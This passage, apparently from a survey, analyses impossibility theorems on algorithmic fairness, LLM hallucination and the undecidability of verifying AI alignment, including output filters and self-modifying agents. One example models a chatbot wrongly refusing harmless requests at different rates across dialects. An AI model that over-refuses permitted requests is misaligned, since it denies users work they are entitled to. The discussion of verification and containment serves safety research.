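COMPAS produces scores, and somebody has to choose the cutoff above which a score counts as high risk. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that needs no cutoff. They considered scores between 0 and 1 and three conditions:

- Calibration within groups means that, in each group, a share $s$ of the people with score $s$ reoffend.
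- Balance for the positive class means that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class means the same for people who don't reoffend.

Let $y$ be the average score of people who reoffend and $x$ the average score of people who don't. By the two balance conditions, $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so $(1-p)x + py = p$, which we can rearrange as

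$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,x = 1-y$$

The right side is the same for both groups, so if the base rates differ, the left side can be the same only if $x = 0$, which makes $y = 1$. Everyone who reoffends must then have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. For scores, equal base rates and perfect prediction are therefore the only exceptions.

### Why the results apply to learned predictors

Class membership is the easiest of the test questions to answer here, because the identity is arithmetic on four counts of people. It holds whether the predictor is a neural network, a questionnaire, a judge or a coin toss. Random predictors need no new proof, since each run produces its own counts. A larger model or more training data can help only by making the predictor more accurate.

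The conflict arises from the two groups' base rates, which do not depend on the predictor, whereas the bad input in the sorting theorem depends on the sorter. The conflict also does not require a rare input, because it concerns rates over the whole population.

A predictor can partly avoid the conflict by leaving some people unlabeled. The identity then applies only to the people it labels and uses their base rates, which the predictor could make equal across groups by leaving enough cases unlabeled. But if a judge then decides the unlabeled cases, the identity applies to the combined decisions of the judge and the predictor.

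The meaning of the counts is less certain. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the reoffending that risk tools predict as future arrest. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, the recorded base rates will differ even if the behaviour doesn't. The identity still holds for the recorded outcomes, but equalising error rates measured against them may not be what anyone wants.

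### Hedden's objection

A conflict between criteria matters less if fairness doesn't require all of them. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) considers eleven criteria and argues that at most one of them, calibration within groups, is necessary for a predictor to be fair.

In his argument, everyone receives a coin labelled with its true probability of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The obvious way to predict whose coin will land heads is to use the labelled probability as the score, and to predict heads if it is above one half. This method ignores the rooms and no other method can be expected to do better, so it seems perfectly fair.

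Now suppose that the rooms contain these coins, and that each kind lands heads exactly as often as its label predicts:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| False negative rate | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.75 | 0.6 |

The method violates ten of the eleven criteria at once, although the base rates are equal, and only calibration is sure to hold. It makes more mistakes in room B simply because the coins there are harder to predict.

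An obvious reply is that rooms are not like races, since nobody has been oppressed for being in room B and the room doesn't influence how a coin lands. Hedden accepts this, but says that one fair method that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness doesn't require it. He also accepts that a violation may be evidence of unfairness, for instance that a predictor relies on a stand-in for race. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with three colleagues, who argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. If they are right, a criterion that doesn't matter for coins could still be necessary for predictions about people.

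Hedden's example seems to refute the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates. But calibration alone allows scores that hardly anyone would call fair. In the Broward County data, for example, a score of 0.51 for every Black defendant and 0.39 for every white defendant would be calibrated. Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not sufficient, and suggests that a fair predictor may also have to ignore group membership. These two requirements can conflict. If the coins' labels are missing, and we know only that every coin in room A has a probability of 0.1 and every coin in room B has a probability of 0.3, a calibrated score has to depend on the room.

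Hedden also separates predictions from the decisions that people base on them. A fair prediction can lead to an unfair sentence, and the remedy may then be to change the sentencing policy. Chouldechova's paper shows how the effect of unequal error rates depends on that policy. If a high-risk label adds a year to a sentence, the gap in average sentence between Black and white defendants who don't reoffend is one year times the difference in their false positive rates. With rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, the gap is about 80 days. A court could equalize the error rates by using a different cutoff for each group, but the identity applies to the resulting labels too, so their predictive values would differ between the groups.

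Smola and Smola prove a different kind of result, which holds even when base rates are equal. Many fairness criteria compare the average of some quantity in two groups. A finite number of averages can agree while the groups still differ in other ways, so there is always a further criterion that detects the difference. They conclude that no finite checklist can certify a predictor as fair. That conclusion treats every statistical difference between the groups as a possible source of unfairness, but Hedden's two rooms differ without anyone being treated unfairly. The theorem shows that a finite checklist can miss differences between groups, but it doesn't show that a predictor that passes the checklist is unfair.

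### Small tolerances

Few people insist that error rates be exactly equal. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if their three conditions hold approximately, then either the base rates are approximately equal or the predictions are approximately perfect. How much this rules out depends on how far apart the base rates are, how accurate the predictions are, and how much deviation from the conditions is acceptable.

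Smola and Smola give an explicit bound. Let $S$ be a calibrated score and let $Y$ be 1 for people who reoffend and 0 for everyone else. If the average scores of the two groups differ by at most $\varepsilon$ among people who reoffend, and also among people who don't, then in each group

$$\text{average of } |S-Y| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{|p_a-p_b|}$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the base rates. With the 12-point difference in the COMPAS data, a tolerance of 0.01 requires an average error of at most 0.08, which is close to perfect prediction. A tolerance of 0.05 allows an average error of 0.42. For comparison, giving everyone a score of 0.5 has an average error of 0.5. So the conflict is severe at one tolerance and mild at another that many people would accept.

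Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, looked for compromises between fairness criteria in five real datasets, including Ukrainian exam results, Taiwanese loans and American census data. For each of 32 combinations of a prediction task and an attribute such as sex or race, an optimisation program searched for a set of people to select so that the FPR, FNR and PPV were nearly equal across groups. At least 30% of the selections had to be mistakes, which excluded perfect prediction. The program found a solution for 29 combinations. Bell and colleagues conclude that each rate can be kept within 5 percentage points across groups when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20, but they are unsure how far this generalises.

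The size of the difference in base rates does not fully predict whether a solution exists. The Ukrainian German exam had no solution, with base rates of 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students. A task about travel times had solutions even though its base rates differed slightly more, ranging from 49% to 69% across racial groups. The identity helps explain this because it depends on the odds, which differ by a factor of almost 4 in the exam data but only about 2.4 in the travel data.

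These results show only that suitable selections exist, because the program knew the true outcomes when it chose whom to select. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a predictor that does as well without knowing the outcomes. A tolerance in percentage points is also lenient when error rates are low. The better predictor described earlier, with false positive rates of 5% and 1.7%, would pass a 5-point test, although people in one group would be about three times as likely to receive a wrong high-risk label, a larger disparity than the nearly twofold one ProPublica complained about.

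### Fairness criteria for open-ended text

A language model that reads a job application and answers "interview" or "reject" is a predictor, so the identity applies to it unchanged. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the conventional case and focuses more on general-purpose use, where the terms of the identity may have no meaning. When a model drafts a wedding speech, for example, no later outcome can make the speech a false positive. The text may not be about any identifiable person, and the relevant groups vary between uses.

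Choosing a population is also difficult for a general-purpose model. A court can check a risk tool against the defendants in its own district, but a general-purpose model has users in many places with many purposes. Its training text doesn't supply a population for calculating base rates either, because it isn't a database of people.

Anthis and colleagues argue that other approaches to fairness fail too. A lender can delete the gender column from a table, but deleting every sign of gender, nationality or religion from ordinary text would distort it, and models can infer many such traits from a person's writing. This information is also sometimes necessary, for example when the answer to a medical question depends on whether the patient is pregnant. Combining two fair models also doesn't guarantee a fair system.

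"The Impossibility of Fair LLMs" concludes that general fairness is impossible for a language model, but it acknowledges that its claims are not developed mathematically, so this is not an impossibility theorem. When a false positive rate is undefined, the criterion is neither met nor violated, and the identity linking error rates to base rates doesn't apply. The argument is better evidence that nobody has yet defined general fairness for such a model. The paper also cites a theorem by Tosca Lechner and colleagues, which it summarises as showing that no nontrivial model can be fair on all the data distributions it might meet. That is a very strong demand, because a model in use meets only some of those distributions.

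Smola and Smola prove a result about learned features, the internal representations that a model computes from its input. If base rates differ between two groups, and the features have the same distribution in both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome, then the features carry no information about the outcome. This is because each group's overall distribution is a mixture of the distributions for the two outcomes, weighted by the group's base rate. When the weights differ, the mixtures can match only if the two outcomes have the same distribution. The result would also apply to a language model's features, but only for a specified outcome and specified groups. Developers often train features before anyone knows which outcomes they will help to predict.

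Many tests of language models don't use outcomes. For example, some measure whether a model completes sentences about men and women with equally positive words. These tests can detect a pattern across many outputs, unlike Venugopal's definition of non-bias, which applies to one output at a time. Anthis and colleagues don't accept equal results on such tests as proof of fairness, since even in ordinary prediction few people think equal treatment rates alone make a system fair.

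The identity becomes relevant again once someone specifies a use. Suppose a chatbot refuses harmful requests, and reviewers can judge which requests really are harmful. A false positive is a refusal of a harmless request. If 2% of requests in one dialect and 1% in another are harmful, and refusals have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both, the chatbot refuses about 0.4% of harmless requests in the first dialect and 0.2% in the second. Retraining could not remove this difference without making the PPV or the FNR unequal across the dialects, unless it eliminated refusals of harmless requests entirely.

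## Computability theorems on hallucination and alignment

Computability theory is the study of what programs can compute with no limit on time or memory. Researchers have used it to argue that every language model must hallucinate, and that no method can check whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning it behaves as people want. The proofs on both topics rely on the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

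### Hallucination in a formal world

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models, whatever the architecture, training data or prompt. They use the following definitions:

- A language model is a total computable function from texts to texts. This means that it is deterministic and finishes on every input. Training takes the model through a series of states, and $h^{[i]}$ is its state after $i$ examples.
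- The ground truth is a function $f$ that assigns exactly one correct output to every text. A formal world is the set of all pairs $(s, f(s))$, and the training examples come from this set.
- A model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if every one of its states gets at least one input wrong:

$$\forall i\;\; \exists s:\;\; h^{[i]}(s) \neq f(s)$$

In everyday use, a hallucination is a plausible but false output. The formal definition counts any output that differs from the one $f$ prescribes, even if it is implausible or true. If $f$ prescribes "Paris", then "It's Paris" and "I don't know" are both errors. A model that gets only one of all possible texts wrong counts as hallucinating, just like a model that gets them all wrong.

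### The diagonal argument

Suppose there are only three models, and they answer three questions as shown below. The last row is the ground truth that the proof constructs.

| | Is 7 a prime number? | Is a shark a fish? | Is Oslo in Sweden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | yes | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | yes |
| Model 2 | no | yes | **no** |
| Ground truth $f$ | no | no | yes |

We construct $f$ by reversing each answer on the diagonal (in bold). Model 0 answers "yes" to the first question, so $f$ defines the correct answer as "no". The same reversal makes Model 1 wrong on the question about sharks and Model 2 wrong on the question about Oslo, so all three models hallucinate with respect to $f$. The construction also works for an infinite list of models, because there are infinitely many texts to use as questions.

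Xu and colleagues prove three theorems in this way:

- *Theorem 1.* For every computably enumerable set of models, there is a computable ground truth with respect to which all of them hallucinate. A set is computably enumerable if a program can list its members one by one. According to Xu and colleagues, all existing language models run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time is at most some fixed power of the input's length, and one such list contains every model of this kind.
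- *Theorem 2.* There is also a ground truth on which each of these models is wrong infinitely often. The correct output for question $k$ has to differ from the outputs of all models from 0 to $k$, so Model $k$ is wrong on question $k$ and every later one. In the table, the answers to the third question are "no", "yes" and "no", so $f$ would need some other output, such as "maybe".
- *Theorem 3.* For every computable model, there is a computable ground truth on which that model is wrong infinitely often.

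The ground truth $f$ in Theorem 3 has to depend on the model, because any computable $f$ is itself a program from texts to texts, so some model reproduces it exactly.

A model's state depends on examples from $f$, and $f$ depends on what the state outputs, but the construction isn't circular if the examples arrive in the order of the questions. The state in row $k$ has then been trained on at most the first $k$ examples, and the proof fixes those answers before it reaches that row. The question constructed to make a state fail is therefore never one that the state was trained on.

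Xu and colleagues also prove that if the ground truth $f$ belongs to a computably enumerable set of total computable functions, some learner stops making errors after finitely many examples. The learner can go through the functions in order and use the first one that fits all the examples so far. Each wrong function listed before $f$ differs from $f$ on some input, so an example eventually rules it out.

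### The step to real models

Xu and colleagues reason that real models are computable and that the formal world is part of the real world, so hallucination is inevitable in the real world too. Real models belong to the theorem's class when they choose their output deterministically. The bigger problem is that the theorems need infinitely many inputs, while a real model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length, so it has finitely many possible prompts. A program that memorises every example will, after enough examples, have the right output for each possible prompt, whatever $f$ is. None of the three theorems therefore holds when prompts are bounded. The memorised table would be far too large to build, but that is a resource limit unrelated to the diagonal argument.

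The ground truth in the proof is also unlike anything people ask about. In the table, 7 counts as not prime because Model 0 answered that it is prime. Wherever the model on the diagonal answers a yes-or-no question truthfully, $f$ is false about the actual world, so $f$ becomes less truthful as the models improve. The facts that users want to know don't change to contradict whichever models exist. The formal world is part of the real one only in the sense that somebody could write down $f$ and quiz a model on it. Guerzhoy found the same gap between arbitrary functions and the particular ones a claim is about in the intractability proof about human-like intelligence.

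We can still write a real prompt that works like the diagonal construction. If we ask a model "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?", it will be wrong whether it answers "yes" or "no". So will a person who has to answer yes or no, though a second model can correctly predict the first model's answer. The model can also reply that neither answer would be true, which is correct and useful. The worst case therefore exists for real models too, but it is rare and does little harm.

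Abstaining doesn't avoid hallucination under the definition, which counts "I don't know" as an error whenever $f$ prescribes something else. Yet Xu and colleagues also write that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, and they limit their conclusion to models that eventually answer some question outside their training data. If abstention is allowed, the core of the argument doesn't need computability. When every ground truth is possible, whatever the model answers to an unseen question, some ground truth fits all the examples and gives a different answer. This is an indistinguishability argument, with two ground truths in place of the two scholarship users. It shows that neither models nor people can guarantee correct answers to questions that have no connection to anything they have learned.

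Xu and colleagues also tested five models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4, between December 2023 and May 2024. They asked the models to list all strings of a given length made up of the letters a and b. Every model failed at length 7, although the complete answer is only 128 strings, or 896 characters. Xu and colleagues link this to the doubling of the number of strings with each additional letter, which means that no polynomial-time model can list them for every length. But such a model can easily list 128 strings, so the theorem doesn't explain the failure. Xu and colleagues also told the models not to answer with a script, although a short script solves the task. In another test, the models had to return the fifth character of a string. All five failed on strings of 256 characters even though the positive theorem covers this task, so diagonalisation caused neither this failure nor the earlier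 one.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument and prove a somewhat stronger version of it. They allow each input a set of acceptable outputs and show that there is a single ground truth for which every computable model gives unacceptable outputs on infinitely many inputs. That ground truth can't be computable, since otherwise some computable model would match it.

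They then ask how often these errors occur. Suppose users ask question 0 with probability 1/2, question 1 with probability 1/4, question 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from 20 onwards makes infinitely many errors, but those questions have a total probability of $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. A theorem that counts wrong inputs therefore gives no lower limit on the error rate.

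Suzuki and colleagues prove that, given enough training examples, a suitable training method can bring the error rate as close to zero as one likes, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. This holds for every ground truth and every distribution of inputs, provided that the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the questions the model is later asked and that their outputs are all acceptable.

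The proof uses rote memorisation. The program stores every example and returns an empty text for any other input. Long inputs are rare in total under any distribution, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The program therefore only needs to store all but the least likely of the shorter inputs, and a large enough sample will probably contain these. It needs so many examples because an empty text counts as an error here. If an empty text counted as an abstention, a program with only ten examples would never hallucinate, but it would hardly ever answer.

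The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the inputs. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ possible texts of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no training method avoids this in the worst case. If all questions are equally likely and there are at most half as many training examples as questions, at least half of the questions are missing from the training data. For any training method, there is a ground truth under which the model gets nearly all of the missing questions wrong, so its expected error rate is about one half or more.

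Natural language has a structure that a model can learn, but their theorem assumes nothing about it. They therefore see the result as a reason to look for assumptions that fit natural language, and don't conclude that useful models need this much data. Until somebody finds such assumptions, the positive theorem is about as far from practice as the negative one. It shows that infinitely many errors don't imply a noticeable error rate, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a model with a low error rate.

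Suzuki and colleagues also conclude that if hallucination is a problem in practice, it is caused by the data or the algorithm, not by an innate limit. This goes a little too far. The theorem rules out diagonalisation as the explanation, but if the necessary data could never exist, that would be a fairly innate limit too. Error rates from rare facts, for example, follow from a statistical argument that doesn't use diagonalisation.

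The claim of inevitability has spread well beyond the technical literature. In a talk about the paper, Suzuki gave a Nature news article and a Wikipedia page as examples of texts that assume it. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also treats the diagonal result as a practical boundary. It concludes that its version of Theorem 2 "establishes hallucination as pervasive rather than exceptional". The one-in-a-million example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow.

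The survey's proof of that theorem also contains a mistake. For question $k$, the proof contradicts the model whose number is the remainder when $k$ is divided by $k+1$. That remainder is always $k$, so the proof contradicts each model only once instead of infinitely often. The mistake is easy to fix by going through the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which returns to every model infinitely often. With this order, two possible answers are also enough.

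### Questions about programs that may not halt

Another line of argument starts from the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can solve. As Suzuki and colleagues report, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) used it to construct a concrete case of unavoidable hallucination, and concluded that we need to "live with" hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* gives a short proof that every computable model that always answers "halts" or "runs forever" is wrong about infinitely many programs:

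1. Suppose a model were wrong about only finitely many programs.
2. Somebody could put the correct answers for those programs in a table.
3. A new program could look in the table first and use the model's answer for everything else.
4. This program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Whether a program halts doesn't depend on any model, so in that respect this argument is better than the diagonal one, which constructs its ground truth to contradict the model. But this argument relies even more on forbidding abstention. A model with a code interpreter can avoid ever being wrong by running the program for a million steps, answering "halts" if it halts in that time and "I don't know" otherwise. The survey objects that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness", which is true, but incompleteness isn't hallucination.

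The survey is also wrong to claim that the impossibility extends to everyday questions such as "Will this loop terminate?", because the theorem only rules out a method that answers correctly for every program. Many loops obviously terminate, such as one that counts down from ten, and a model can be right about every loop its users ever ask about.

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) extends these results to models with random output. In its version of the diagonal argument, every output is correct except the model's most likely one. If there are $N$ possible outputs, the most likely one has a probability of at least $1/N$, so the model errs with at least that probability. This bound is very weak, since with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and outputs of ten tokens, $1/N$ is $10^{-50}$.

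The guarantee becomes much stronger with a small change, which is to make the only correct output the one that the model is least likely to give. With $N$ possible outputs, the model then errs with probability at least $1 - 1/N$. Randomizing the output therefore doesn't avoid the diagonal argument, just as it didn't avoid the CAP theorem. But the result still relies on a ground truth constructed to contradict the model.

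Wang and colleagues illustrate their theorem with the prompt "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating", and count a refusal as a failure. The wording makes the task impossible, so a model that declines it has made no false claim.

Wang and colleagues also argue that retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt, offers an "absolute escape". They model retrieval as an oracle, a device that returns the correct output for every input, and prove that a model that copies the oracle never hallucinates. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the search always finds the right answer, which is the difficult part. In their experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model with retrieval correctly answered about 98.6% of questions about invented scientific facts. They report a score of 76.5% for robustness when 15%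 of the data was corrupted.

Xu and colleagues are more cautious about retrieval, noting only that Theorem 3 doesn't apply when a model gets information about $f$ from outside its training examples. If the documents are fixed before anyone chooses $f$, however, the model and the documents together form one computable function, and the diagonal argument still applies. Retrieval helps because people write documents about facts that already exist, so those facts also can't be the output of a diagonal construction against the finished system.

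### Rice's theorem and alignment

By Rice's theorem (1953), every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, meaning no program can determine, for every program, whether it has the property. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover the length of a program's code, which isn't a semantic property and is easy to check.

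Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply this to AI. They assume that somebody has written a judge, a program that looks at an input and an output and either approves or disapproves. A system is aligned if the judge approves its output on every input. Their informal proof is a diagonal argument:

1. Suppose there is a verifier that takes the code of any system and always correctly returns "aligned" or "misaligned".
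2. Write a system that runs the verifier on its own code. (A program can always obtain a copy of its own code.)
3. If the verifier returns "aligned", the system gives an output that the judge disapproves of. If the verifier returns "misaligned", the system gives only approved outputs.
4. The verifier is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

Here we build a model to contradict the verifier, whereas in the hallucination proof we built a ground truth to contradict the models. The theorem shows only that no single method can correctly decide alignment for all systems. It doesn't prevent people from proving whether a particular system is aligned. For example, if a customer-service program can only choose among ten replies, and the judge approves all ten for every question, anyone who reads the code can see that the program is aligned in this sense.

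The theorem also doesn't exclude a verifier that sometimes returns "can't tell" but is right whenever it gives a definite answer. A developer who deploys only the systems it certifies would have to reject some good ones, but would never deploy a bad one.

Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from components with proven properties, using only operations that preserve those properties, instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems afterwards. They also describe a simple filter that runs the judge on each output before anyone receives it and replaces any output the judge rejects with one it accepts. The combined system is aligned by construction, provided that the model and the judge always halt. The filter takes extra computing time, and the substitutes may be less useful than the model's own outputs. The larger difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want, and Rice's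 theorem does not address that problem.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same theorems. It uses the results of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. But undecidability means that no method predicts every case, and such a system may still be easy to predict in the cases that matter. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is contained or harmful. Fox (2024) disputes this use of the theorem in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, which develops a separate formalism for such traits and concludes that the theorem doesn't settle the question in general.

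### Too many prompts to check

Melo and colleagues point out that alignment is decidable for an ordinary neural network that always halts and takes inputs of a fixed size. If the inputs have $L$ bits, a program could run the network on all $2^L$ of them and apply the judge to each result. A language model with maximum prompt and output lengths belongs to this class.

The limit on input size makes alignment decidable. Halting alone isn't enough, despite the title of their paper. A system can accept inputs of any length and, on an input of length $n$, run the verifier on its own code for only $n$ steps. If the verifier has returned "aligned" by then, the system gives a disapproved output, and otherwise an approved one. This system always halts, yet the verifier either gives the wrong answer about it or never returns one.

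Decidable in principle doesn't mean feasible, as some round numbers show. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and accepts prompts of 100,000 tokens, the number of prompts of full length is

$$(10^5)^{100{,}000} = 10^{500{,}000}$$

There are $10^{50}$ possible prompts of just ten tokens, too many to test. A machine that checked a billion billion per second would need about $3 \times 10^{24}$ years, while the universe is about $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years old.

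These numbers rule out testing every prompt, but not other methods. For example, a short proof can show that a sorting program works on every possible list. For piecewise-linear networks, Melo and colleagues suggest going through the network's linear regions instead of individual inputs. Whether such methods can work for large models is a question about complexity rather than computability.

The choice of property matters more when output is random. When a model samples from its full distribution, every token normally has a positive probability, so any text is a possible output. We therefore know, without checking any prompts, that we can't guarantee such a model will never produce a forbidden sentence. To give a useful guarantee, we would have to limit the sentence's probability or block it with a filter.

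### Agents in an unbounded loop

An agent can go beyond this finite class. Suppose an ordinary program calls a model repeatedly until the model outputs "done", and the model can read and write files of unlimited size. Each call still has only finitely many possible prompts, but the files can have infinitely many contents. If the model can reliably look up a rule in a table, the agent can run any program. The file contains the program's data, and in each step the model reads one symbol, looks up what to write in its place and moves to the next position.

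It is undecidable whether this fixed agent will ever send a certain message, given the initial contents of the files. The files could contain any program, followed by an instruction to send the message once the program has finished. A method that always correctly determined whether the agent would send the message would therefore solve the halting problem.

The agent may still be safe, and it may be possible to prove it. If a filter checks every message before it leaves the machine, the forbidden message will never get out, whatever the files contain, and nobody has to predict what the agent will do. Such a filter can enforce safety properties because it only has to stop the first violation. But it can't make a stuck program succeed, so it can't enforce a liveness property, such as that the agent eventually finishes its task. Limiting the number of steps makes the agent's behaviour decidable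 again, but it also cuts off some tasks that would have finished.

Real storage is finite too. An isolated, deterministic agent with one terabyte of storage has at most about $10^{2.4\text{ trillion}}$ storage states, so in principle we could run it until it stops or repeats a state of the whole machine. In practice this is no more feasible than deciding the unbounded case.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues that finiteness doesn't help enough. He accepts that safety is decidable for one fixed finite system, though intractable in the worst case, but argues that a system that modifies itself may turn into any of infinitely many others. He uses a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no method can decide for every logical statement whether it is true of all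 finite structures. He also applies Rice's theorem to the modifications and concludes that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change.

Gumbau Mezquita infers that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate. This again confuses a single method that works for all systems with a proof about a particular system. Suppose a system adopts a new version of itself only if a simple checker accepts a proof that the new version has the safety property and keeps the same rule for later changes. If the checker is sound and nothing can bypass it, every later version is safe, although nobody knows in advance what those versions will be. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, and this one does sacrifice something, because the system has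 to reject any improvement if it can't find the required proof. His theorems don't establish how many useful improvements it would lose.

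## Statistical lower bounds on a language model's errors

Statistical theorems about hallucination start from how language models learn and give a minimum error rate that depends on the training text. We can estimate this rate by counting how often facts occur in that text. The diagonal argument gives no error rate for the questions people ask, because it constructs a ground truth to contradict the models.

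### Calibration in a base model

Calibration means the same thing for weather forecasts as for risk scores. On days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

A base model is a language model that has been trained on next-word prediction but not trained further. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) extends calibration to base models by looking at the statements they generate. If a model is calibrated, then for any probability $z$, the statements it generates with probability $z$ each have an average probability of about $z$ in real text.

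Good prediction and truthful generation are different goals. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write such sentences. But a sentence of this kind that a model makes up will almost certainly be false.

### Counting the facts that appear once

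A calibrated model has to give some probability to facts that are missing from its training text, because real text contains many such facts. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, gives a rough value for this probability.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 are about 100 famous people, who come up eight times each, and 200 are about people who come up only once. We can estimate the chance that the next birthday statement from the same source is about someone the corpus doesn't mention by taking the share of statements about people who come up exactly once, which is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. This works because if we remove a statement at random and treat it as the next one, the person it is about is missing from the remaining 999 exactly when that person came up only once. The error of the estimate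 shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of statements $n$ grows.

The 20% estimates how often the source mentions people who never appear in the corpus. We count the 200 people who come up once only to make this estimate. The model has seen their birthdays and may remember all of them.

### Kalai and Vempala's bound

Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule lets us work out from other facts. They make the setting as favourable to the model as they can. Every statement in the training text is true, and nobody gives the model a misleading prompt, or indeed any prompt. They also assume that, given the training text, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other. For a corpus with $n$ documents, each containing at most one such fact, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

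$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here the hallucination rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement of this kind. Miscalibration is how far the model is from being calibrated. The fraction compares the number of true statements with the number of plausible false ones.

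If 20% of real statements concern facts absent from the training data, a calibrated model has to generate unseen statements at a similar rate. It can't tell which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all the unseen statements it generates are false.

The bound is useful only when false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the fraction in the formula is $300/364$, or about 0.82. With 20% of birthdays seen once, the right side is negative and the bound is uninformative. The bound is informative for statements like the one about the tuna sandwich, which combine a person, a food, a place, a time and a reason, and so have an almost unlimited number of possible false versions. If half of all such posts appear once in the training text, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the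 posts it generates of this kind.

### The birthday example

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved a sharper theorem that does cover birthdays. *Nature* published a later version of their paper in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which contains the current statement of the theorem and adds experiments on four leading models.

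In this theorem, a prompt asks for one arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday. Each prompt has one correct answer, which is equally likely to be any of the possible answers and independent of the answers to other prompts. "I don't know" counts as valid, and the training text may contain it. Let $s$ be the share of the $N$ training examples that answer a prompt which no other example answers. With a probability of at least 99%,

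$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has, and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. For birthdays, $m$ is 364.

Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once and the model is perfectly calibrated, so $\delta = 0$. With a billion training examples, the second and third terms are each about half a percentage point, and the error rate is at least about 19%. With only a million examples, the third term is almost 12 points, and the lower bound falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly the best possible, by describing a calibrated model that reproduces every birthday in its training text and picks dates at random for everyone else. With a billion examples, that model's error rate is at most about 20%.

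These rates assume that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, so they ask for Einstein's birthday far more often than that of somebody with a single obituary. A calibrated model may make hardly any errors if users ask only about celebrities, but nearly every date it gives will be wrong if they ask only about people missing from the training text.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the trained model not depending on a birthday that was missing from its training data, so we can treat that birthday as drawn at random after training. This is the same argument as the one about dog owners who send the same prompt but need different doses, with 365 possible dates instead of 20 possible doses. In that argument, the model could avoid every error by always abstaining. A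 calibrated model can't do this, because it abstains only about as often as the writers of its training text do.

We can check this with a model that remembers everything it has seen and replies "I don't know" to anything else, so it never makes an error. About 20% of real birthday statements are about people who are missing from the training text. The model gives those statements no probability, so $\delta$ is about 0.2 and the bound falls to zero.

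The rule that picks the output also matters, because the theorem is about models that sample from their full distribution. Suppose writers admit to not knowing a birthday 1% of the time. For an unseen person, a calibrated model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1% and each date about 0.27%. If the rule always picked the most probable complete answer, the model would abstain for every unseen person. But models generate text piece by piece. If the month comes first, each month has a probability of about 8%, so a rule that always picks the most probable next word produces a month and then a day. The same model can therefore guess or abstain depending on how its output is picked.

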